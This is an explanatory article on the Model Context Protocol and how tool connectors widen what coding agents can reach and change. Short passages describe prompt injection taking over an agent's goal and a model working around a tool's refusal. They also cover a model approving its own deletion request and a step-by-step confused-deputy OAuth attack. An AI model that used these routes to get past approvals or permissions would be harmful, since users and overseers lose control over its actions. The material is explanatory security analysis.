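# Tool-Integration Protocols and the Widening Reach of Coding Agents

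## What does a tool-integration protocol do, and what is a bounded assistant?

A tool-integration protocol is a shared set of rules that lets an AI application find and use outside software and data. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Makers of coding tools were among its first adopters, and software development remains its main use. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading, writing and executing code. Once a user has enabled the right connections, the agent can read a bug report in a ticket system, change the code in a repository, inspect a cloud account and post the outcome in a team's chat, all in one run.

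Coding agents began as tools for well-defined jobs, such as fixing a function or explaining an error. Whether the new connections to other tools turn them into general-purpose operators depends partly on their permissions, actual use, reliability and safeguards. It also depends on how the terms are defined, which needs to be clarified first.

### Language models, tool calls and agents

A language model takes in text and produces text. That text may contain useful instructions, but some other process has to follow them, as *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained when OpenAI first connected its chatbot to outside services. Most other software can act, but only on exact requests. An application programming interface (API) is the set of exact requests that a program accepts from other programs. A weather service's API might accept a place name and return a temperature, and a code host's API might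 accept a branch name and open a request to merge that branch.

A tool call connects the two. In June 2023, OpenAI gave developers a standard way to make one, called "function calling". The developer first describes each available function to the model, including its name and the arguments it needs. A user then types something like "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday". Instead of an ordinary reply, the model produces a structured record that names the function send_email and fills in a recipient and a message. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text, and the model continues from there. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company trained its models both to detect when a request needs a function and to fill in the arguments in the right form.

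The model can act on the mail server only by producing a request, which ordinary code carries out or refuses. Every permission check and every "allow this action?" prompt happens after the model produces the request and before the code carries it out.

When the loop repeats, the result is an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition, but agents usually plan, decide and act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. The guide lists an agent's parts as a model, instructions, memory, planning, tools, and protocols for reaching the tools, together with controls on what the agent may do and a log of what it did. In a coding agent, the model requests a test run, reads the error, opens a file, edits it and requests the test again, repeating these steps until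 the test passes or someone stops it.

In 2023 and 2024 a coding agent could typically reach one project's files, a terminal, and a few integrations that its maker had built by hand. GitHub at first used function calling to connect its Copilot assistant to outside functions. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* describes the rest of the field as a patchwork of custom extensions, editor plugins and agent frameworks that each worked a little differently. Some products were deliberately more limited. ChatGPT's first code interpreter ran Python in a sealed environment with no internet access, and its first web browser could fetch pages but could not submit forms.

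### Five hundred integrations or sixty

Suppose ten AI applications each need to work with fifty services. If developers connect every application to every service separately, they write and maintain up to 10 × 50 = 500 integrations. If everyone adopts one shared standard, each application and each service implements it once, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. In general, n applications and m services need up to n × m separate integrations, or n + m implementations of a shared standard. GitHub gives the smaller example of five AI clients and ten internal systems, which need fifty integrations. Each has its own login procedure and ways of failing, and many are liable to break at the next model update.

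The standard saves more integrations as the number of applications and services grows. An eleventh application requires fifty more integrations without the standard and one more with it. A single application saves nothing, since 1 × 50 is slightly less than 1 + 50. The benefit comes from other people writing the service's side of the integration. In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools or data from a system, and a host is an application that runs a model and supports the protocol. Once a service's owner, or anyone else, writes a server, any host can use it. For the reach of coding agents, this probably matters more than the labour saved, because the agent's maker no longer has to foresee which systems its users will want.

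The figure of 500 is an upper bound, since nobody wants every possible pairing. The figure of 60 counts implementations and is a poor measure of hours of work. The standard removed a great deal of duplicated integration code, but much of the difficult work remains. A common message format does not make fifty services agree on how to identify a user or on what "close this ticket" entails. The protocol's maintainers reported on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization.

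### From plugins to a foundation

The idea of a common connector is older than MCP. OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023, with Expedia, Slack, Wolfram and Zapier among the first partners. A plugin's developer supplied a machine-readable description of an API, and ChatGPT added the documentation for the user's enabled plugins to the text that the model read. MCP hosts do something very similar today. The programmer Simon Willison remarked in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that the plugin mechanism made ChatGPT much more interesting as a general-purpose tool. OpenAI expected open standards to emerge and said it was working on an early attempt at one.

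Plugins and function calling did not become that standard. Each provider had its own version, and a connector built for one was of little use with another. Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer who later joined MCP's steering committee, told GitHub that these attempts "just didn't get much traction".

Anthropic published MCP, created by its engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, on 25 November 2024. The stated aim, in Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, was to connect assistants to the systems where data lives, so that models would give better and more relevant responses. That aim concerns reading data, but from the first day assistants could also use MCP to change things. The launch included ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, Git, the Postgres database and Puppeteer, a program that operates a web browser. Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model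 Context Protocol*, picked out as a favourite a server that let Claude create tables and run both read and write queries in a database on the user's own computer.

The early version was clumsy. It had 13 example servers, which only Claude's desktop app could use. The servers had to run on the user's own machine, and users had to edit a configuration file by hand to switch one on. The development-tool makers Zed, Replit, Codeium and Sourcegraph were already working with the protocol. Support for OAuth, a common standard for granting one program limited access to another, later made it practical to reach servers over the internet. GitHub credits that step with opening the protocol to large organisations.

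OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced in April that it would follow. Their endorsement as competitors mattered a lot because a shared standard is worthwhile only when many applications use it. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the Linux kernel and other open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. After the transfer, no single AI company owned the standard, but Anthropic stated in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* that the governance model would stay the same, with the existing maintainers in charge of technical decisions.

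At the time of the donation, developers were downloading MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries for building hosts and servers, more than 97 million times a month. By 28 July 2026, when the maintainers released a major revision of the specification, monthly downloads had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). On the same day, the maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads across the four kits they support most fully. The two figures may differ because they cover different kits, but Anthropic did not specify which ones it counted.

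Neither total is a count of users. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so one busy team can generate thousands of downloads, while a server that a company hosts online can serve many people with hardly any. The totals are decent evidence that developers have settled on this standard, but weak evidence about what agents do with it. Anthropic's statement that millions of people use the connectors in Claude's directory every day is more relevant to that question, though it also doesn't specify what people use the connectors for.

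Newcomers often confuse MCP with the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced. MCP standardises how an agent communicates with tools, which are programs that answer defined requests, whereas Agent2Agent standardises how an agent communicates with other agents, which can plan their own steps.

### Autonomy, goal complexity and action space

The phrase "more powerful", often used to describe an agent that has been connected to more systems, combines several properties that can vary separately. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of public MCP tools, distinguishes three of them.

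| Measure | Meaning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How far the agent can carry out tasks without outside direction, such as follow-up prompts | How people configure the system, including how often it must stop for approval |
| Goal complexity | How well the agent can pursue high-level aims by breaking them into parts and adapting its plan over time | The ability of the model, the amount of text it can take in at once, and its memory |
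| Action space | The set of actions the agent can take in the world | The tools it has |

Stein drew on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which grades agents on four dimensions: autonomy, goal complexity, generality (the breadth of tasks an agent can handle) and efficacy. The autonomy scale runs from a system that acts only as its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. Above zero, the goal complexity scale runs from a system that pursues a single goal directly to one that generates its own goals. Efficacy is the dimension most similar to action space, but it also accounts for how consequential the agent's environment is, so the same degree of control scores higher in the physical world than in a simulation.

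Action space is a narrower idea and is easier to observe. IMDA adds that an agent's range of actions depends on both the tools it may use and the permissions attached to them. A database connector that can only read gives an agent a very different action space from one that can also write, even if the two have the same name.

Tools directly affect only the third measure. Suppose a company connects a coding agent to its cloud account but keeps the same model and approval settings. The agent still stops for approval under the same rules, so its autonomy has not changed, and the model is no better at breaking a large problem into parts. But the agent can now shut down a server, which it could not do before under any instruction. Stein makes the same argument with real products. Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri seek the user's input at most steps because their makers configured them that way,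 while Claude Code can complete many steps from one prompt because its settings allow it. By contrast, ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, a browser tool with the login details, or a code-execution tool with the right credentials.

The two measures are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that access to external knowledge can raise goal complexity, because an agent that can look things up is not limited to what its model learned in training. Memory is also hard to place, because Stein treats it as part of what determines goal complexity, but the study's classification of tools includes some whose function is memory. A connector that stores notes between runs would seem to raise both measures.

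Autonomy can also increase indirectly. Before a coding agent was connected to the ticket system, a person had to copy the bug report into the chat and could notice if something in it was odd. The connector removes that person from the process, even if nobody changes an approval setting.

A clean test would measure one model before and after someone connects it to new tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's published profiles come close, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools one step above ChatGPT-3.5 without them on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. But these are different models, and the paper attributes the newer one's higher goal complexity to stronger reasoning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tools. It is therefore accurate to say that new tools directly affect the action space, but too strong to say that they don't affect the other two at all.

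The size of an agent's action space depends on what its tools can do as well as how many it has, so one general-purpose tool can enlarge it more than fifty narrow ones can. A tool that transfers a single cryptocurrency adds one kind of action, while a browser, a terminal, or a whole computer opens an environment without fixed limits. An agent that can click and type on a computer can do most of what a person can do there, including things for which nobody wrote a connector.

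### Bounded assistants and general-purpose operators

A bounded assistant is an agent whose task, reachable systems and possible effects are limited in advance. The limits must exist before the agent starts and must not depend on its judgment during the work. One example is a coding agent that works on a copy of one repository, has no network access and can only propose changes for a person to review. Another was ChatGPT's first browser, whose designers left out form submission to reduce safety risks. IMDA recommends setting such limits at the planning stage, chiefly by restricting which tools and outside systems an agent can reach. It also notes that an organisation can set separate permissions for each agent in a group of specialised agents, which is harder to do with a single agent that has many tools.

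A general-purpose operator is an agent that can pursue varied goals across many systems, and change those systems, with little step-by-step direction. If told "customers are complaining about slow checkout, sort it out", an operator might read the complaints, trace the fault, rewrite the code, deploy the new version, enlarge the database server and reply to the customers.

An operator in this sense must rate high on all three measures, which rules out some agents that seem to qualify. An agent that can search fifty company systems but write to none of them has wide sight but very little power. An agent that controls an entire computer but waits for a person to approve each click has a huge action space but almost no autonomy. Most agents in use fall between the two definitions, and the same agent can move along the range as its user changes the settings.

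Connectors do not broaden a model's competence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave the unconnected ChatGPT-3.5 the same grade for generality as Claude with tools. The chatbots of 2023 could already discuss contracts, databases and marketing plans, but they could act on them only through the person reading the screen.

A serious objection to putting so much weight on tools is that a bounded goal stays bounded whatever tools are available. If someone asks an agent to repair a failing test, and the repair touches two files while forty other connectors go unused, those connectors have changed nothing in the world. On this view, an agent is an operator because of the breadth of the goals people give it and the freedom they allow it, and by Stein's account tools determine neither. Stein also grants that a large action space is not in itself a harm.

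The objection is right about every run that goes as intended, but a goal restrains an agent only through the model's interpretation of it. People phrase goals loosely, and a model could read "get the build working again" as including a change in cloud permissions if the agent is able to make one. A prompt injection can also replace the goal. The model mistakes text in a web page or a ticket for instructions, and the original task no longer limits what the agent does. OpenAI was already warning developers in June 2023 that untrusted data in a tool's output could lead a model to take unintended actions.

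When the goal fails as a limit in either of these ways, the remaining limits are the tools, their permissions and any approvals people still require. Stein similarly argues that, with misaligned models, the model determines the tendency to misbehave and the available tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action. A limit on the tools, unlike a limit in the task, holds even when the agent has misunderstood its task. The objection is therefore only as strong as agents' record of keeping to a narrow task when they have access to broader tools.

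## How does one session work across several systems?

Suppose a coding agent has to resolve a ticket about failing card payments in an online shop. It needs the ticket, the code, the server logs, the customer records and a browser for testing the repair. These are usually in five systems from different makers, which may not be connected to one another. MCP connects each system to the host, the application that runs the model. The model then carries information from one system to the next in its context, the text it takes in each time it produces output.

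### Host, client and server

A host exchanges messages with servers through internal components called clients. According to the Model Context Protocol architecture guide, the host creates one client for each server, so an agent with five servers has five clients, each with its own connection. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification describes these connections as isolated and makes the clients responsible for maintaining security boundaries between servers. MCP therefore gives the ticket server no route to the customer database, even when the same agent uses both.

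The model, which often runs in a data centre far from the host and the servers, never exchanges messages with a server. MCP standardises how the host learns what a server offers and how it sends it calls.

The client starts a local server as a subprocess, a second program that runs on the user's machine under the client's control. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) transport rules, the two exchange lines of text through the subprocess's standard input and output. A local server typically has only one client. Local servers suit things that are already on the machine, such as project files or a browser.

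A remote server runs independently, usually on its owner's computers, and can handle requests from many clients at one web address. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires the client to send each message as a separate HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser makes when someone submits a form. The agent in the payments example would probably use a browser server on the developer's laptop and remote servers for the ticket system and the cloud provider.

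The messages mean the same thing on both routes, so where a server runs makes no difference to the model. The maintainers, however, have to support two sets of code, so they plan to have local servers use HTTP as well, still sent through standard input and output.

### What a server offers

A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. A tool is a function the server runs on request. A resource is data the host can load, such as a file or a database record, and a prompt is a reusable template for an instruction. The ticket server might offer a tool that adds a comment, a resource that holds the team's rules for writing bug reports, and a prompt for summarising a long discussion.

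Tools matter most for an agent's reach because they are the part of a server that can change something. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification, describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke a tool based on the user's request and its own understanding of the context. The chapter recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. The protocol leaves the design of any approval step to the host.

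The categories overlap a little in practice. A tool's result may contain a whole resource or a link to one, so a model that calls a search tool can receive the full text of a file.

### From a list of tools to a result

The client first sends the server a tools/list request. The server returns an entry for each tool, with its name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which specifies the tool's arguments, their types and which ones are required. An entry may also include a schema for the tool's output and annotations that describe how the tool behaves. The host then puts some or all of this information into the model's context.

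A model chooses between tools mainly by their descriptions. One sample in the specification is a tool named execute_sql, which takes two arguments, a region and a query, and has the description "Execute SQL on Google Cloud Spanner". (SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and Spanner is one of Google's databases.) To find a customer's record, a model has to infer that the record is in that database and then write a suitable query. The schema guarantees only that the query is text. It can't show whether the query is sensible, or whether it reads a row or deletes a table.

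Tool names may clash when a session combines servers, because each server's developer chooses them independently. A ticket server and a code server may both offer a tool named search. The specification recommends that the host tell them apart, for instance by prefixing each name with the server's identifier. A server can vary its list of tools according to the caller's permissions, so two people who connect to the same server may give their agents different tools.

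When the model calls a tool and the host allows it, the client sends a request named tools/call. Here is such a request for the payments example, in which the model wants to look up a customer whose payment failed:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "execute_sql",
    "arguments": {
      "region": "us-west1",
      "query": "SELECT created, currency FROM customers WHERE id = 5571"
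    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "my-app", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

| Part | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| jsonrpc | The version of JSON-RPC, a general convention for writing requests and replies as structured text | Client |
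| id | A number that matches the reply to this request | Client |
| method | The operation, in this case running a tool | Client |
| name | The tool to run | Model |
| arguments | The values for this call, which should fit the tool's input schema | Model |
| _meta | The protocol version, the application's identity and the optional features it supports | Client |

The client also adds a credential if the server requires a login.

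The server runs the query and returns a result with the request's id. The result may contain text, images or sound, as well as structured data that ordinary code can check against the tool's output schema. The host adds the result to the context in which the model made the request, so the model can use both the customer's currency and the original ticket in its next decision.

This last step varies between hosts. A server may return the same output as text and as structured data, and its developer cannot tell which a given host will show to the model. The maintainers acknowledged the problem in an August 2026 Model Context Protocol blog post and plan to redesign the result format.

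Errors take two forms. If the client asks for a tool that does not exist or sends a malformed request, the server returns a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. If the tool fails, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation. In the specification's example, a travel tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past and supplies the current date. Hosts should pass such explanations to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. An agent can therefore often recover from a bad query without human help. A tool's refusal can reach the model in the same way, so the model may try to work around it.

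### The same call before and after July 2026

MCP names its versions by date. The 25 November 2025 and 28 July 2026 versions give an agent much the same abilities but differ in how a client reaches a remote server.

Under the 2025 version, a client had to send a request named initialize before it could call a tool with tools/call. The initialize request stated the protocol version, the application's name and the features the application supported. The server replied with a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request. A popular service runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. The identifier tied the client to the copy that had issued it, so operators had to route each client back to that copy or give all the copies a shared store of sessions.

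The 2026 version removed the opening exchange and the session. Each request now carries, in the _meta part shown above, the information that the client used to send once, so any copy of the server can answer it. The client also repeats the method and the tool's name in the HTTP headers, where network equipment can read them without opening the message. A company could use those headers to block one tool for everybody while allowing the rest.

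The new design, which the maintainers call "stateless", is much simpler for operators. It removes the record on the server that connected one call to the next. The agent is affected less than the name might suggest, because its own session, meaning one continuous run with one context, is kept in the host and does not change.

In the new version, if the stream carrying a reply breaks, the reply is lost, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to send the call again as a new request. Repeating a search is harmless, but if the tool had charged a card or posted a comment before the connection broke, the second call could do it again unless the server's developer has guarded against duplicates.

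Both versions will remain in use for some time. Anthropic announced on the day of the release that it was introducing the new version across Claude's products, and the official code library for Ruby lets a server support both old and new clients. Later changes should come at a steadier pace, since Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) commits the maintainers to two releases a year.

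### Handles: memory that the model carries

Many jobs require a server to connect one call with the next. For example, a browser server must apply a click to the right open page, and a shop's server must add an item to the right basket. Without a session, the server returns an explicit handle, an identifier that the model includes in its later calls.

The specification illustrates this with a shopping basket. The model calls create_basket, and the server returns the identifier bsk_a1b2c3. To add an item, the model calls add_item with that identifier as its basket_id argument. The server stores the basket's contents and looks them up by that identifier on each call. The protocol has no special category for handles, so a handle appears as ordinary text in one result and as an ordinary argument in the next call.

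The Model Context Protocol release-candidate announcement argues that visible handles often work better than hidden session data, because the model can combine handles from different tools and pass them between steps. The maintainers base this on their own experience and give no measurements. Angie Jones, a vice-president of the Agentic AI Foundation, adds that the host and server can log a visible handle as part of the workflow, which makes it easier to reconstruct what an agent did. However, continuity now depends on the model. A model that confuses two handles of the same kind could test its repair in the wrong browser window, and a server that accepts both handles would not reject the request.

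Security depends on what a handle lets its holder do. Jones (2026) warns in *MCP Is Growing Up* that a basket_id or browser_id could become a "magic token with unlimited power" if developers are careless. The specification advises developers to treat a handle as a name and to check on every call that the caller may use what it names. This check is possible only where callers log in. On a server without logins, anyone who has the handle can use it, so the identifier should be impossible to guess and should expire. Whether a handle alone grants access is important because handles sit in the model's context alongside everything else.

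### Questions in the middle of a call

Sometimes a server needs an answer from the user before it can finish. A tool may lack a necessary detail, or its developer may want the user to confirm a drastic action. MCP's term for asking for this input is elicitation.

Servers used to send these questions over a connection that the client held open. Under the 2026 version, the server ends the exchange by returning an input_required result, which contains the question and data about the unfinished job. The maintainers' example is "Delete 3 files?", with yes or no as the answer. The client collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer and the data attached. Any copy of the server can then complete the job, because the request contains everything it needs.

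A server may send a question only while it is handling a client request, so every question traces back to something the user or the agent started. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, told the Model Context Protocol blog that the change would let the company's tools request confirmation before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data.

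This is weaker than a safeguard built into the server, because the server cannot observe who answers. Under the guidance for long-running jobs, clients should present such questions "to the user or model", so in some hosts the model that requested the deletion could also approve it. A developer who wants a human decision has to rely on the host to obtain one, or ask for it by a route the agent does not control.

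### Tasks for long work

A database query takes a fraction of a second, but a full run of a project's automated tests may take half an hour, and a manager's approval may take a day. Few network connections stay open that long. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an official extension for such cases. (An extension is an optional addition to the protocol, which both the client and the server must support.)

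When a call will take a long time, the server saves the job as a task and immediately returns a task identifier. The client checks on the task at intervals with a tasks/get request. A task can be working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled. If the job needs an answer from the user, its status changes to waiting, and the client sends the answer separately. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that these questions blocked in the 2025 version but no longer do. When the task is completed, the client receives the result that an ordinary call would have returned.

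Tasks let work continue after a connection drops. If the developer's laptop crashes during a test run, the restarted client can pick up the same task, provided it has stored the task's identifier. The host can also do other work while the task runs.

A user cannot always stop a task once it has started. The client can send `tasks/cancel` at any time, and the server must acknowledge the request but does not have to stop the work. Closing the agent does not necessarily stop it either, so a deployment started as a task could finish after the user has changed their mind.

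### The failed payments, step by step

The following example shows how these pieces work together in one run. Its details are invented, as are all the tool names except execute_sql. The user's instruction is "Fix ticket PAY-318".

| Step | System | Tool | Read or write | What enters the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket system | get_ticket | Read | The complaint, its date and the number of a failed order, A-1042 |
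| 2 | Code repository | search_code | Read | The function that charges cards, and a recent change to it |
| 3 | Cloud account | query_logs | Read | An error, "currency missing", and the customer's number, 5571 |
| 4 | Customer database | execute_sql | Read, though the same tool may be able to write | The customer's record, which is old and has no currency |
| 5 | Browser | open_page, then submit_form | Write, to a test copy of the shop | A browser handle, then a page that confirms the payment |
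| 6 | Code repository | create_pull_request | Write | The number and address of the pull request |
| 7 | Ticket system | add_comment | Write | Confirmation that the comment is in place |

The ticket gives the agent little more than an order number. The agent searches the repository and finds that the payment code changed on the day the complaints began, and that it now takes the currency from the customer's record. This suggests a cause but does not prove it. The agent then searches the cloud logs for order A-1042 and finds an error message and a customer number. It puts the customer number into the database query shown earlier and finds that the currency field is empty, because the record dates from before the shop began to store currencies.

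Between steps 4 and 5, the agent edits the code to use the order's currency when the customer's record has none. It needs no MCP server for this, because a coding agent has its own tools for editing files and running commands. It then opens a test copy of the shop in a browser, keeps the browser handle, and pays with a test card. When the payment goes through, it opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change, which other developers can review. Finally, it posts the cause and a link to the pull request on the ticket.

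Three of the seven steps write to a system, all after the agent has collected the evidence. A careful programmer would follow the same order, but the protocol doesn't require it. The same tools were available from the start, so an agent too sure of its first guess could have commented on the ticket at step 2.

The agent also chooses its steps based on results that no programmer specified in advance. If the logs had shown an expired certificate, the agent would have had no reason to query the customer database and might have needed a different part of the cloud account. It can adapt this way with only the tools and a model that can interpret their results, while a conventional script would need a branch for each possible cause.

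### Where the systems meet

At almost every step, the model copied information from one system's answer into a request to another. It took an order number from the ticket system to the cloud logs, a customer number from the logs to the database, and a link from the code repository to the ticket. The servers only answered the model's requests and sent nothing directly to each other.

Five systems form ten pairs. To automate this job the traditional way, programmers would have to write a link for each pair that exchanges data, matching the fields of one system to those of the other. With an agent, they write none of these links. Adding a sixth system creates five more possible pairs, and the agent can use all of them as soon as someone switches the connector on. The shared standard makes it easy to connect a system to a host, but the systems work together because the model can read an error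 message and write a query.

Nobody reviews the links between systems because nobody defines them. A developer who links a customer database to a ticket system has to choose which customer details may appear in tickets. When a user simply switches on both connectors, the model selects what to copy during the run. In the payments example, a summary of the cause could easily put the customer's name in a ticket that the whole company can read.

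The servers can't easily catch this. The ticket server receives a comment with no information about where its contents came from, and only the host has the full sequence of calls. The 2026 version standardises the names of the labels that let a monitoring system follow a call from the host through the server and into whatever the server contacts. An organisation that collects these traces can reconstruct the run afterwards as one connected record, which can help explain a mistake but would not have prevented it.

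Hosts bring results from different servers together in one context, but MCP does not require this. The protocol leaves context management to the application, so a host could give each server to a separate agent with its own context, or remove sensitive fields from a result before the model receives it. The more a host separates or filters results, the less freely the agent can combine what it finds. Long lists of tools and results also take up space in the context, which is a practical reason to limit what goes in.

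Some data may soon move between systems without entering the model's context. In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol blog presented a draft extension for files. Under the draft, the model requests a transfer and the client sends the file directly to its destination. The model receives a confirmation, but the file's contents and the upload address stay out of its context. This makes it practical to move a 40-megabyte report. However, an agent could also transfer a file it has never read, and the draft leaves open whether hosts must restrict where files can go.

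### Letting the server speak first

In the payments example, someone had to tell the agent about the ticket because the protocol's core rules allow no alternative. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, clients send requests and notifications, servers send responses and notifications, and "no other message direction exists". A server can announce that its list of tools has changed, but only on a stream that the client has already opened for such notices. A new ticket therefore waits until a person, a timer or a separate script starts the agent.

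The maintainers want to change this. The 16 November version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap lists server-initiated events among its priorities. The plan includes channels and subscriptions through which servers can send updates to clients, and webhooks, which are messages that one service sends to another's web address when something happens. One purpose is to tell a client when a long task has finished, so that it doesn't have to keep checking. The plan also covers subscriptions to events in the systems behind the servers, such as a ticket system.

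Some of this work is further along than the roadmap suggests. The Model Context Protocol's index of proposals lists an Events extension, dated 5 October 2026, as final. That status applies to the proposal, not the software. Under the *SEP Guidelines*, the protocol's rules for making changes, acceptance moves an extension to a beta stage, and it needs a second proposal to become stable. The protocol's *MCP Extensions* adds that stability requires an independently built client and server that work together. Even stable extensions stay off until a developer turns them on.

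The next release of the core specification is due on 30 March 2027, later than the original target of December 2026. The maintainers describe the roadmap as current thinking, not a commitment, and proposals not ready by mid-January will have to wait for a later release. Extensions develop separately from the core, so hosts could start supporting events before March.

Teams can already build the equivalent with a script that starts an agent whenever a ticket arrives. A standard would make that arrangement available to any host and any server, as MCP did for tools. The payments run could then begin with the customer's complaint, before anyone had read the ticket. The agent would have the same tools as before, but its user would have decided weeks earlier, when setting up the subscription, what kind of event should start it.

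## Whose permissions does the agent use?

Connecting an agent to a service and giving it authority there are separate acts. A connector only gives the host a way to send calls to a service. The service decides whether to carry out each call, mostly based on the credential sent with it. With a read-only credential, the execute_sql tool in the payments example could only look up customers, but with the database administrator's password it could delete every record.

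An agent usually uses a person's credential, so it acts with that person's rights, and the service may be unable to tell the agent's requests from the person's. How much of those rights the agent gets depends on how it gains access. It may run under the person's account on a computer, use a key the person has pasted into a file, or receive a token after a login.

### An account, a key or a token

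A local server may need no credential, because the operating system treats it like any other program the user starts. The Model Context Protocol's official guide to local servers warns that such a server "runs with your user account permissions" and can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. The guide's sample configuration restricts a file server to the Desktop and Downloads folders, but the server's own code applies that restriction. The operating system would let the program open any file the user can open.

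Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that local servers also inherit the process environment, a set of named values that a program receives when it starts. Developers often keep passwords and keys there. In one scenario from *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, a tool prints these values during a routine configuration check and returns an OpenAI key, an Amazon cloud key and a database address. A server may therefore hold credentials unrelated to the purpose it was installed for.

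This route is common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a security vendor's finding that 50.8% of developers across nearly 10,000 environments had at least one MCP server installed. The figure deserves some caution because the vendor sells products for this problem.

An API key is a string that a service issues to an account holder and accepts in place of a login. The user pastes it into the host's configuration file, and the server sends it with each request. The Model Context Protocol specification's *Authorization* chapter (2026) tells local servers to take their credentials from the environment, which in practice often means a pasted key. A key carries whatever rights its creator gave it and works for anyone who has it. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes servers whose developers had left working keys in the code, including an Excel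 tool with a key to Google's Gemini. Anyone who copied that key could run up charges on the developer's account.

With OAuth, the user logs in at the service and never gives the agent a password. The service issues an access token, a digital credential with stated limits called scopes. A token with the scope files:read lets its holder read files, and changing them might need files:write. Scopes limit what an application may do for a user, but they do not define the user's own permissions, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains. In a well-built service, the agent gets only what both allow:

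agent's rights = user's rights ∩ token's scopes

Approving a broad scope cannot give an agent a right the user lacks, such as deleting a repository. The same scope therefore gives an agent much more access when an administrator approves it.

### The login for a remote server

When a developer first connects an agent to a remote ticket server, the login involves the client, the ticket server and an authorization server, which checks who the user is and issues tokens. The ticket server's owner may run the authorization server or use one run by another company.

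1. The client sends an ordinary request without a token. The ticket server refuses it with the code 401 and the address of a document about how to log in. It should also name the scopes that the request needs, such as tickets:read.
2. The client reads the document, which names the authorization server. It then fetches that server's own description and records its identifier, called the issuer.
3. The client identifies itself. The preferred way is to give a web address where the client's maker has published a description of it.
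4. The client generates a random secret and derives a second value from it. It opens the user's browser at the authorization server's login page and sends along the derived value, the scopes it wants and the address of the ticket server.
5. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code and, if it follows the newer advice, its issuer identifier.
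6. The client compares that identifier with the one it recorded. If they match, it sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server, which returns an access token.
7. The client repeats its first request with the token attached, and attaches the token to every later request.

The secret in steps 4 and 6 is part of a technique called PKCE. An attacker who intercepts the code in the browser cannot exchange it for a token without the secret, which the client has kept. The model takes no part in these steps and does not need to see the token.

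The user's main chance to limit the agent comes at step 5, but the rules leading up to it tend to favour broad permissions. If the ticket server does not name the scopes it needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this by arguing that a general-purpose client cannot know which scopes matter for tickets or databases, so the user should decide. The list is supposed to contain only the minimum scopes, but the guide calls publishing every possible scope a common mistake. When a server's developer makes this mistake, the user is asked to approve a long list of permissions with a single button.

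Scopes also grow during use. If the agent tries to close a ticket with a read-only token, the server refuses the request and identifies the missing scope. The client then asks the user to approve a new token that combines the old scopes with the new one. This preserves permissions that other operations need, but the flow has no step for giving a scope back, so an agent that needed to delete something once can still delete things afterwards.

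### How authority reaches the wrong party

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into doing what the program is authorized to do but they are not. MCP servers are prone to this because many of them sit between a client and another service. Suppose a company runs an MCP server that passes requests to an online storage service and always uses the same identifier with that service. The MCP security guide describes how an attacker could exploit this setup.

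A developer logs in to the storage service through the MCP server and approves the server's access. The storage service records the approval in a cookie in the developer's browser. Later, an attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, using a return address the attacker controls, and sends the developer a link that starts a login. When the developer clicks it, the storage service finds the cookie and recognizes the MCP server's identifier, so it skips the consent page. The MCP server then sends its authorization code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges the code for a token. The attacker can now use the storage service as the developer.

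The specification requires servers of this kind to get consent for each client separately. The consent page has to show the client's name, the scopes and the return address, where the result will be sent. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the logins of 119 servers and found that 114 let an anonymous client register any return address. One of the weak servers gave coding agents access to a company's records of software errors. The researchers confirmed the flaw without taking over a real account.

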